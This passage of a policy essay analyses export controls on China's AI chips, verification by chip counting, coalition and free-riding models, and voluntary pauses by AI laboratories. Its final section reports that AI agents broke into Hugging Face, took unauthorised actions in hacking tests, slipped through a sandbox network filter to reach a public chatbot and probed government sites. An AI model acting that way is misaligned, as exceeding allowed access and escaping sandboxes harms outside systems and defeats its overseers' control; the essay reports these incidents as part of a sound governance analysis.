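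China nevertheless has between a ninth and a seventh of America's compute, so much of it must come from foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for tighter controls, forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027 and get another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports these figures and notes that both the rentals and the smuggling are now under scrutiny.

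Others think smuggling is much larger. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is roughly a million H200s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of cooling and other equipment. Those chips would be only 7% of China's compute if the total were above 21 gigawatts, so SemiAnalysis is probably counting many more smuggled chips than the Institute for Progress. SemiAnalysis sells data to the chip industry and its investors, so it gains from striking numbers, but it has no obvious reason to favour either government.

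Individual cases confirm that the trade is substantial. Anthropic says American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import.

If America ended both renting and smuggling under the new rule, and the Institute's forecast is right, China would lose about 39% of its expected advanced compute. A seven-to-one American advantage would become about 11.5 to one. Anthropic cites a similar estimate of 11 to one under tighter controls.

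That large difference in chips would have a smaller effect on research. If research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's rule holds, Chinese research would slow by about 22%. In Gan's simulation, a slowdown of about that size made a 12-month pause by the leader only slightly safer. Better enforcement would therefore help a leader that paused alone, but it would not make the pause safe.

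The rule has at least had an immediate effect. In its first weeks, companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and serve customers from foreign data centres. That would move training, the more dangerous work, to places where American licences have less influence.

### Counting chips under an agreement

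If China agreed to a limit, inspectors could use the same supply chain to count chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from very few factories. Scher and colleagues want governments to track each new chip from the factory and find existing chips through mandatory reports, sales records, intelligence and inspections.

The basic method is to count the chips and track where they are. A register records each chip when it leaves the factory, and each owner declares where its chips are. Inspectors visit data centres, read serial numbers and check that chips reported as broken really are. If the factories made ten million chips and inspectors can account for only 9.9 million, they know that 100,000 are missing. They can then demand to visit any building where they suspect some of those chips are.

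Electricity use and satellite images help inspectors choose which buildings to inspect. A site with 200,000 H200s would need about 280 megawatts, as much as a couple of hundred thousand American homes, along with power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite could see. A hundred sites with 2,000 chips each would be much harder to spot, but also harder to use for a single training run, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. Whistleblowers can help expose a scattered project, since it would still need engineers who know what it is for.

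Plan A's estimates make verification look affordable. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, about 99% of relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips "couldn’t keep pace with the transparent projects".

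A hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the world has 20 million chips, a covert project has 1% of them, and an open project has half. The open project has 50 times as many chips as the covert one, so by the square-root rule its research goes about seven times as fast. The gap grows because only the open project can easily buy more chips.

But this reasoning works only if the open projects keep advancing. Under a halt they would stop, and the covert project would only need to pass them. Its 200,000 chips could perform MIRI's 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours if it could use them together. Missing 1% of the world's chips may be acceptable in a slowdown like Plan A, but it is much more dangerous under a strict halt, where inspectors would have to find the project itself.

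Existing chips would be the hardest to count. Outsiders know little about where they are now, as the wide disagreement about smuggling shows. A company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that it bought them, so an agreement would probably need to offer such companies an amnesty. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC, because American and Taiwanese records don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei won't name its memory supplier, so it may also object to foreign inspectors counting its chips.

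A country that bans AI development on its own can't carry out inspections abroad, since its rivals haven't agreed to any. It has to rely on spies, satellites and its own companies' sales records. These might reveal a huge new data centre, but they would provide much less information about what its chips were doing.

### Threatening to throttle China's supply

China might accept inspections in return for chips. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed such an exchange in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), shortly after the heads of several American laboratories had called for a slowdown. They assume that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that China prefers a mutual deal to carrying on without one.

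In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard often refuses a joint pause because it would preserve the leader's advantage. A threat to slow the laggard down anyway makes refusing less attractive.

Whether the threat to throttle China's chip supply works depends on how strongly China believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing is worth 4 to China with its present chip supply and 2 with a throttled one. A deal is worth 3 to China if the United States keeps its side, and 1 if the United States signs and then throttles the supply anyway. Without a threat, China refuses the deal, because racing is worth 4 and the deal is worth at most 3.

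Now let *t* be the probability China gives to the United States throttling it if it refuses, and *k* the probability that the United States keeps its word if China signs. Refusing is worth 4 − 2*t* and signing is worth 1 + 2*k*. China signs if

*t* + *k* > 1.5

If China is certain that the threat is real, it still has to be more than 50% sure of the promise to sign. If it is equally sure of both, it has to be more than 75% sure of each. So a government that makes credible threats but is bad at keeping promises may get no agreement. A more generous deal lowers the confidence China needs. If the deal were worth 4 to China, perhaps because it included a share of the gains from later AI, 60% confidence in each would be enough.

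Both probabilities look low at present. The United States approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China in the first half of 2026, then tightened its rules in the second half. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which suggests that the bureau did not want the credit. Days later, Trump lobbied for Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of selling chips to China, to return as Nvidia's chief executive. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the controls will last.

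China also has reason to doubt American promises. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that the Chinese government said the November rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two countries. China has an interest in making that complaint, but what it believes matters more here than whether the complaint is fair.

The United States has already given away some of its leverage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China for allowing sales of H200 chips. If he had withheld the chips, he could have offered them later in exchange for limits on AI.

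### What weakens the leverage

China is trying hard to end its reliance on American chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this effort began long before export controls, and that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. A threat to withhold chips puts less pressure on a government that already limits how many its companies may buy. Export controls also help Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market.

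Chinese companies seem much keener on foreign chips than their government is. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic argues that China shows little sign of catching up, despite years of heavy state investment, because it lacks EUV machines and can't make enough high-bandwidth memory.

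Anthropic is probably right about the next two or three years. New factories take years to build, and Huawei's own admission about supply also supports this view. The case is weaker for a halt that might last decades, because China would have time to develop its own machines, and its government would be determined to avoid a second chip embargo.

Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute and no new chips could match the leader's current training runs in about 21 months. Anthropic replies that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. That would slow a country working alone, but it could also copy methods developed elsewhere. If the leader had stopped, there would be fewer new methods to copy, though the old ones would still be available.

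Stealing or distilling a finished model avoids most of the cost of training one. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did, although a country with few chips could run only a limited number of copies. Distillation still takes some compute, so Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls would make it less effective.

The chips already in China are the most immediate problem for a ban. Ten thousand H200s, about 1% of SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of smuggled chips, could repeat GPT-4's training in roughly two months at 40% of their peak speed. An embargo could keep China from training something hundreds of times larger, but it couldn't enforce a limit anywhere near GPT-4's level. Old chips eventually fail or become too inefficient to be worth running, so the embargo would constrain China more after several years.

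China can also retaliate. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of several critical minerals to the United States in response to wider American chip controls, then suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. In between, its export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times. Gallium, germanium and antimony are used in products from chips to military equipment, so an American threat to restrict China's AI could lead to shortages in American factories.

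On 24 November 2026, China extended the suspension instead of retaliating against the new chip rule. A researcher at its Commerce Ministry said that China was being patient but still had "many options". According to The Straits Times, the extension matches other parts of the truce that expire on 10 January, so China can still threaten to let the suspension lapse within weeks.

The chip supply chain is also exposed to war. Most of the best processors come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. If China can't buy TSMC's chips, it has one less reason to keep the company's factories in Taiwan safe.

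### Whether controls make an agreement more likely

Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most promising when America has a large lead, because China then has more reason to cooperate. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a wider gap can turn a stag hunt into a game in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Controls that widen the gap could therefore make it easier for America to slow down alone but harder to persuade China to join.

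Export controls may also make an agreement harder to check. Today, a register could cover most of the world's advanced chips with the help of a few factories in friendly countries. If the controls push China to build its own complete supply chain, more of its chips will come from factories that only China can inspect. If negotiators wait ten years to use the chokepoints, these may no longer cover China, the country they most need to check.

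The events of November 2026 are inconclusive. The United States tightened its controls days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two leaders still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The new controls evidently didn't end the talks, but nothing suggests that they produced the agreement, and a promise of minimum guardrails is far from a pause.

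Controls seem most likely to help if the United States says what China could do to have them relaxed, because China would then gain something by accepting limits and inspections. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they only give it more reason to race and to build its own chips. The main terms of the November rule let suppliers apply for licences to serve Chinese companies, but they don't offer China more chips in return for developing AI more slowly.

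## Countries outside the lead: free-riding, coalitions and bans by smaller states

American chip controls depend on factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so third countries matter even in a contest between two leaders. Most other governments have neither a frontier laboratory nor a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. They can still ban advanced AI, join an agreement, or host laboratories that other countries have shut down.

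### A ban by a country that isn't at the frontier

If Portugal banned the development of superintelligence, global risk would hardly change, because nobody there was about to build it. Portugal would lose little for the same reason, though a few researchers might emigrate and some companies might never start.

Such a ban may still be worth passing early. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects AI companies to lobby their governments against joining its proposed halt. A country without such companies can pass a ban before anyone has much reason to fight it, and the ban would then prevent laboratories shut down in other countries from moving there.

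A ban on *using* advanced AI would cost far more. If AI would otherwise have added half a percentage point to growth each year, the economy would be about 5% smaller after ten years than it would have been without the ban. The armed forces would also have to do without tools that their opponents could still buy or download. Yet a country with 0.3% of the world economy might deprive developers of only about 0.3% of their potential sales, too little to change what they build.

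In the simplified model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a country that considers only its own interests sets a carbon price equal to the global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of the world economy. If the damage is $25, a country with a 0.3% share would charge 7.5 cents. Larger countries would charge more, but the world average would be only about 12% of the price that is best for everyone. Countries have the same incentive to do too little to restrain AI. A small country without frontier laboratories has even less reason to accept a costly ban alone, because stopping would add very little safety.

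### Why broad agreements tend to achieve little

Small countries can do more by acting together, if they can maintain a coalition. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives an example with five identical countries. A country that holds back loses 4 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. Members do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does whatever is best for itself.

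| Countries holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

A coalition of two is stable. If one member left, the other would get −1 by holding back alone, so it would stop too, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider joins, because it gets 6 outside and would get only 5 as the third member. A coalition of three is unstable, because a member that leaves gets 6 instead of 5 while the other two continue to hold back. Coalitions of four and five are unstable for the same reason. The agreement therefore ends up with two members and three free-riders, and the countries' combined payoff is 22 out of a possible 55.

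Members stay only if their leaving would make the rest stop holding back too. When restraint is very worthwhile, the rest will continue anyway, so a member can leave and still benefit from their restraint. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, where *c* is what each member gives up by holding back and *d* is the benefit that each country gets from each member's restraint. Here *c*/*d* is 4/3, which gives two members.

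If holding back cost 14 instead of 4, *c*/*d* would be about 4.7 and all five countries would join. If one left, the other four would get −2 each by continuing, so they would stop and the agreement would collapse. But each country would gain only 1 from the agreement, for a total of 5. This illustrates Barrett's finding, which VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises as agreements that are "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

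Barrett gets this result even while assuming that every country keeps the agreements it signs. Inspectors who catch members breaking their promises still can't make other countries join. The exact numbers depend on the model. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* notes that the basic version never produces more than three members, but finds that stable coalitions can be much larger once countries trade with one another.

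### How AI differs

Barrett's result is less discouraging for AI because few countries can build the most dangerous models. With only two countries in the example, both join and get 2 each, because the agreement would collapse if either left. The United States and China could therefore make an agreement that works without New Zealand or Portugal, provided they could verify it. Free-riding becomes a problem again once a third country can build such models, because it would get 6 outside the agreement and only 5 inside. Scher and colleagues expect a third country to catch up a couple of years after the two leaders halt.

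AI may also differ in how countries' restraint adds up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the sacrifices of everyone inside it. Suppose the five countries each get their 15 units of safety only if all of them hold back. Each is then left with 11 after giving up 4 to hold back. If one leaves, the others gain nothing by continuing, so they stop too and everyone ends up with 0. Leaving would therefore take a country from 11 to 0, so the full coalition is stable.

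But the agreement is stable only if all five governments agree about the danger. In the first version, each remaining member would lose 3 if one left. In this version, the others would lose everything if a single government advanced because it thought it could gain more than 11. That risk gives governments that fear AI a strong reason to stay together, but it also means that one government that doesn't fear AI could ruin the agreement.

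Catastrophes that begin at a threshold can also make cooperation easier. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues with groups of six players, who each received €40. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay €120 into a common fund, or everyone in it would face a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. The players could not talk to each other, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

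Barrett calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem. If all six signed, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one refused, the other five could pay a total of €84 and leave the refuser to pay the remaining €36. It would pay because it would then keep €4 for certain, the same amount it could expect on average if the group failed. Refusing would therefore leave it €16 worse off than signing.

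This works because everyone knows where the threshold is. When countries are unsure where it is, a little less restraint makes catastrophe only slightly more likely, so each is tempted to leave the restraint to others. Barrett finds that coordination then usually collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

Nobody knows which AI model would be the first uncontrollable one. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and concludes that it's best to brake now. That is sensible for a single driver, but in Barrett's model, uncertainty about where the cliff is makes it hard for several countries to brake together. A treaty can set a limit, such as a ceiling on training compute, but a country that slightly exceeded it would probably survive, so other countries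 would have to enforce the limit.

### Making outsiders pay

Nordhaus's solution to free-riding is a *climate club*. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2%, on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining, not to match the carbon in each product. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside the club. He finds that fairly low tariffs attract most countries if the carbon price is at most about $50 a tonne.

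In Nordhaus's model, tariffs also have the advantage of benefiting the countries that charge them. In Barrett's example, by contrast, the only way members can punish a country that leaves is to abandon their own restraint, which hurts them too.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares clubs with carbon border taxes, which charge for the carbon in imports but aren't meant to make other countries join anything. Border taxes achieve only 3.4% of what an ideal global carbon price could. A club achieves 33% if the European Union founds it alone, and 68% if the United States and China are also founders. In both club scenarios every country eventually joins, even though the model allows outsiders to retaliate with tariffs.

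Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, are less confident. They point out that Nordhaus assumes outsiders have agreed in advance not to retaliate, though they would have little reason to keep that promise. If outsiders can retaliate, a club is at best a coordination game, like the stag hunt, and may never get enough members.

In the five-country example, once two or more others hold back, staying out is always worth 1 more than joining. Suppose each member's tariffs reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3. Three members can take away only 0.9, which is less than the gain from staying out, so the other countries don't join. Four can take away 1.2, so the fifth joins. A treaty could therefore be written to take effect only once four countries had signed. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiments, groups that needed a majority of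 this kind tried to link trade and cooperation less often than groups in which one player could decide, but they succeeded more often when they tried and did better overall.

An AI club could penalize outsiders with tariffs, or by excluding their AI services and denying them chips, as MIRI's proposal would. The penalty would have to outweigh what a country expects to gain from AI, which may include power as well as money. If staying out also brought a military advantage worth 5, four members would each have to impose a penalty of more than 1.5 instead of 0.3. A club founded by the United States and China could probably impose a large enough penalty on almost any country, but a club of smaller countries could not impose one on either of those two.

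### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The most successful example of trade penalties began with national bans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Boycotts and cheaper alternatives had led almost every American company to stop using CFCs in sprays before the government banned most such uses in 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

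Few countries followed the United States in banning CFC sprays. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that Sweden would start a ban in 1979, while Canada was relying on voluntary cuts as it prepared regulations. The Netherlands, which Andersen and colleagues list among the countries with bans, required only labels at that point. Most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays. European manufacturers denied that alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States no longer contained CFCs.

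A ban in a large market can thus change what foreign companies sell there without changing what they do at home. Global emissions didn't fall for long either, because other uses of CFCs grew enough to offset the reduction. When an international agreement came, the countries that had acted early were at a disadvantage, because others could make their first cuts cheaply by giving up CFC sprays, as the United States had already done.

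That agreement was the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed in 1987. It required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 (UNEP, *Article 4*). The original treaty also planned a ban on imports of products containing CFCs. Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose of these trade rules was to get more countries to join or to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The rules could do both. Non-members that met the treaty's limits were exempt.

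The protocol also offered rewards. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of switching to alternatives. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

However, the protocol solved an easier problem than an AI treaty would face. Barrett argues that CFCs did so much harm, and cost so little to replace, that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries that hadn't joined. Governments would want to ban superintelligence regardless of what others did only if they believed it would destroy whoever built it, and most don't believe that.

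AI is also clearly a much larger business than CFCs were. Scher puts the CFC market at around $10 billion, compared with a stock-market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia in August 2025, though this exaggerates the difference because a company's value isn't comparable with the size of a market. Superintelligence also has no substitute as close as the CFC-free spray can, since weaker AI would only partly replace it.

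### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The Montreal Protocol's fund paid countries to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Dividing gains can destabilise a coalition, however. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share 300 units equally and decide by majority vote. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a majority can overturn any new division in the same way. A fixed exchange between two sides avoids this problem.

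*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such an exchange. Two countries are trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to whichever country makes it first. Research also causes accidents that hurt both. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either country breaks the deal, both race from then on.

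The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader gets certain victory and fewer accidents. Whether both accept depends on the gap:

- If AI has little value before the breakthrough, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, sometimes even without a deal.
- If the early benefits are larger and the breakthrough is very valuable, a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race. At three or more, the leader sees too little threat to make sharing worthwhile.
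- If the early benefits are very large, both countries race whatever the gap.

Money can be a worse inducement than technology. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the gap would keep growing until the leader no longer needed to pay. The laggard would foresee this and might refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to restart, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works, and others in which a deal holds even though the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example when the breakthrough is far away or accidents would be very harmful.

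They compare this deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only barred other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built them within a decade objected, so the superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

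The technology-sharing probably helped bring countries into the treaty, but the evidence on its overall effect is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances with nuclear powers also gave many countries less need for weapons of their own.

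The exchange would fit AI less well in late 2026 than when it was proposed. Anyone can download an open-weight model about three months behind the best public one without promising anything in return, so a leader would have to offer chips or computing time as well. The deal also restrains only the laggard, while the leader carries on to transformative AI. The paper's model leaves out the risk that the leader loses control of that AI. If the leader stopped as well, it would eventually run out of new discoveries to share.

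Countries far from the frontier would get little out of such a bargain, because a leading country has no reason to offer anything in return for the restraint of a country that poses no threat. Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines can bargain with the supply of those products instead.

### What middle powers could do together

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines, processors and memory that AI development depends on. Unlike American export controls, an embargo by these four could slow American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. Taiwan's TSMC could cut off most new processors almost immediately. An embargo by the Dutch company ASML would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had. Neither company could switch off chips already in data centres.

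One country might be enough to block the supply of new chips, but it would bear the whole cost of making every country safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing the race is worth 3 to each of the four, and that an embargo by one of them costs 8 in lost sales and foreign retaliation. No country would act alone, since it would lose 5. If all four shared the cost, each would pay 2 and gain 1. But three could share it for about 2.7 each and still gain, so the fourth would do better to stay out. If one of the three then left, the other two would stop, because each would have to pay 4. The stable coalition therefore has three members and one free-rider, for the same reason that Barrett's has two members and three free-riders.

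The cost could be far higher than 8. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military support, and their chip factories use American software and tools. An American government determined to race could threaten to withdraw both. China could retaliate too, and Taiwan in particular would take an enormous risk by antagonising the two powers at once.

These countries could make a more modest demand, selling chips and machines only to buyers who register where each chip goes and accept inspections. Most sales would continue, so there would be less to retaliate against. Beijing might also trust a register kept by several middle powers more than an American one, although it would remember that the Dutch and Japanese governments have joined American controls. The arrangement would give the leaders a way to check compliance with a ban if they later agreed to one, though it would not itself be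 a ban.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key members of an agreement led by the United States and China. It thinks that if both leaders and their close allies joined, no country outside the agreement could make state-of-the-art AI chips. Under such an agreement, the middle powers would mostly enforce a decision the leaders had already made. Without the leaders, they could delay advanced AI and bargain over it, but they probably couldn't stop it.

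### Regulatory havens

Any agreement that leaves some countries out also gives AI laboratories somewhere to move. Climate economists call a similar problem *carbon leakage*, in which emissions cuts in one country cause emissions to rise in others. Factories may move abroad, and reduced demand for fuel in the country making cuts can lower fuel prices, so people elsewhere burn more. A halt to AI development in one country could likewise send researchers abroad and free scarce chips for its rivals.

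Leakage that is tolerable in climate policy could be disastrous for a ban on superintelligence. If a fifth of a country's emissions cuts leaked abroad, the other four-fifths would still help, but if a fifth of its AI researchers moved abroad and built the forbidden system, the ban would have failed.

A haven for banned AI research would need researchers as well as chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes making it illegal for citizens and companies of member states to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, so that they could not escape the ban by moving abroad. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a haven to recruit. Prosecuting people who moved to a haven would still be difficult if it refused to extradite them.

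A coalition could also refuse AI services from any company that does forbidden research. Barrett and Dannenberg describe how coastal states enforced rules against oil pollution by keeping tankers that broke them out of their ports. Ship owners then had to comply to do business, wherever they were based. Losing that market would deter an AI company that wants customers, but not a government that wants superintelligence for itself.

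Smaller countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, so the MIRI team wants richer members to pay most of the cost. Money for inspectors would be enough to persuade a country like Portugal, but not Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which have data centres or are attractive places to build them. Bans in those countries would close more important havens for AI development, but the countries would give up investment that grows more valuable as others become stricter.

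## What happened when firms and governments held back alone

No government has yet banned frontier AI development, so nobody knows from experience how rivals would respond. The closest evidence comes from smaller measures. AI companies have paused or delayed parts of their own training, Italy lost access to a chatbot for four weeks, the European Union regulated AI earlier than most of the world, and Singapore stopped approving data centres. These measures were all short or partial, and the companies that paused expected to stay at or near the front, so these cases are better evidence about modest restraint than about a ban.

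### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023 that committed it to pausing development if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. It weakened that commitment in February 2026. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor already had a comparable one. A spokeswoman told *Time* that government policy had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", while federal discussions about safety had made little progress. She said the company's decision was unrelated to its dispute with the Pentagon.

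The new policy also gives a more general reason, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this an excuse. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has withdrawn its promise not to release potentially unsafe models and now commits to safety only while it is in the lead. Anthropic plans at least to match any strong safety measures its competitors have, but it can go ahead without them if it makes a considerable effort to match them and fails.

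Holding back only while ahead is close to what Roussel and colleagues recommend, based on their model, for a leader that is comfortably ahead. The rule works badly when the leaders are level. If two companies with equally good AI models both followed it, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their models were dangerous.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the most advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% if it continues. If it stops, the chance falls to 60%, unless competitors respond by becoming more careful. Their added care would have to raise the chance by more than ten percentage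 points for stopping to be worthwhile.

But staff at another laboratory might use the same numbers with their own company in Anthropic's place. They would then carry on too, and each company would think it was making the world safer.

Anthropic's February decision is good evidence that a company founded to make AI safe took the danger of being overtaken seriously enough to rewrite its rules. Because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause instead of pausing, we can't tell from this case whether competitors would have exploited a long pause.

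### Pauses after accidents

Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their training a few months later. The table includes the delay Anthropic announced in November.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error | Two weeks | The rest of its training, and sales |
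| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Several weeks, and longer for some of the training | Most other work, and sales |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its latest models | 20 September to 1 October | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, the stage in which it learns to predict text | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, and sales |

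The first two pauses followed accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs its models. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some teams stopped developing new features. Most of the paused reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, when Anthropic disclosed this.

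OpenAI's second pause came after an agent found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more work on alignment, so the pause may have set it back by more than the 11 days it lasted. It also expected to pause again as new problems emerged, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

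A leading laboratory can therefore stop its most advanced training for a week or two without obvious harm to its position. But customers had little reason to leave, because the products they paid for stayed on sale. Companies also have their own reasons to stop and repair faults, as a factory stops a machine that has injured someone. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. This doesn't show how long either would hold back if a competitor were taking its customers.

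### Six weeks that may delay AI by two or three days

The November delay is closer to voluntary restraint, because Amodei said no accident had prompted it. He wanted to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

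Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while Lifland's estimate is the delay to the arrival of dangerous AI. That estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland's calculation holds back pretraining but lets the company's other research continue, so most of the progress toward dangerous AI continues too.

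Simple arithmetic shows how the result can be so small. Suppose the new model would have made the company's research 6% faster, and the delay has no other effect. After 42 days without the model, the company is about 2.5 days behind (42 × 0.06). This estimate is far cruder than the simulation, but in both, the delay matters only as much as other research depends on the missing model.

Amodei also expects smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. There are reasons to side with Lifland. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. A company that keeps finding better algorithms during a delay can also use them all at once when pretraining resumes and catch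 up quickly.

However, the same article describes a remarkable acceleration in pretraining over the past year. If pretraining is now a main source of progress, delaying it could slow the company more than the model suggests, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate also leaves out any slowdown from moving more than 100 people away from capability work. Still, even five times the estimate would be about two weeks.

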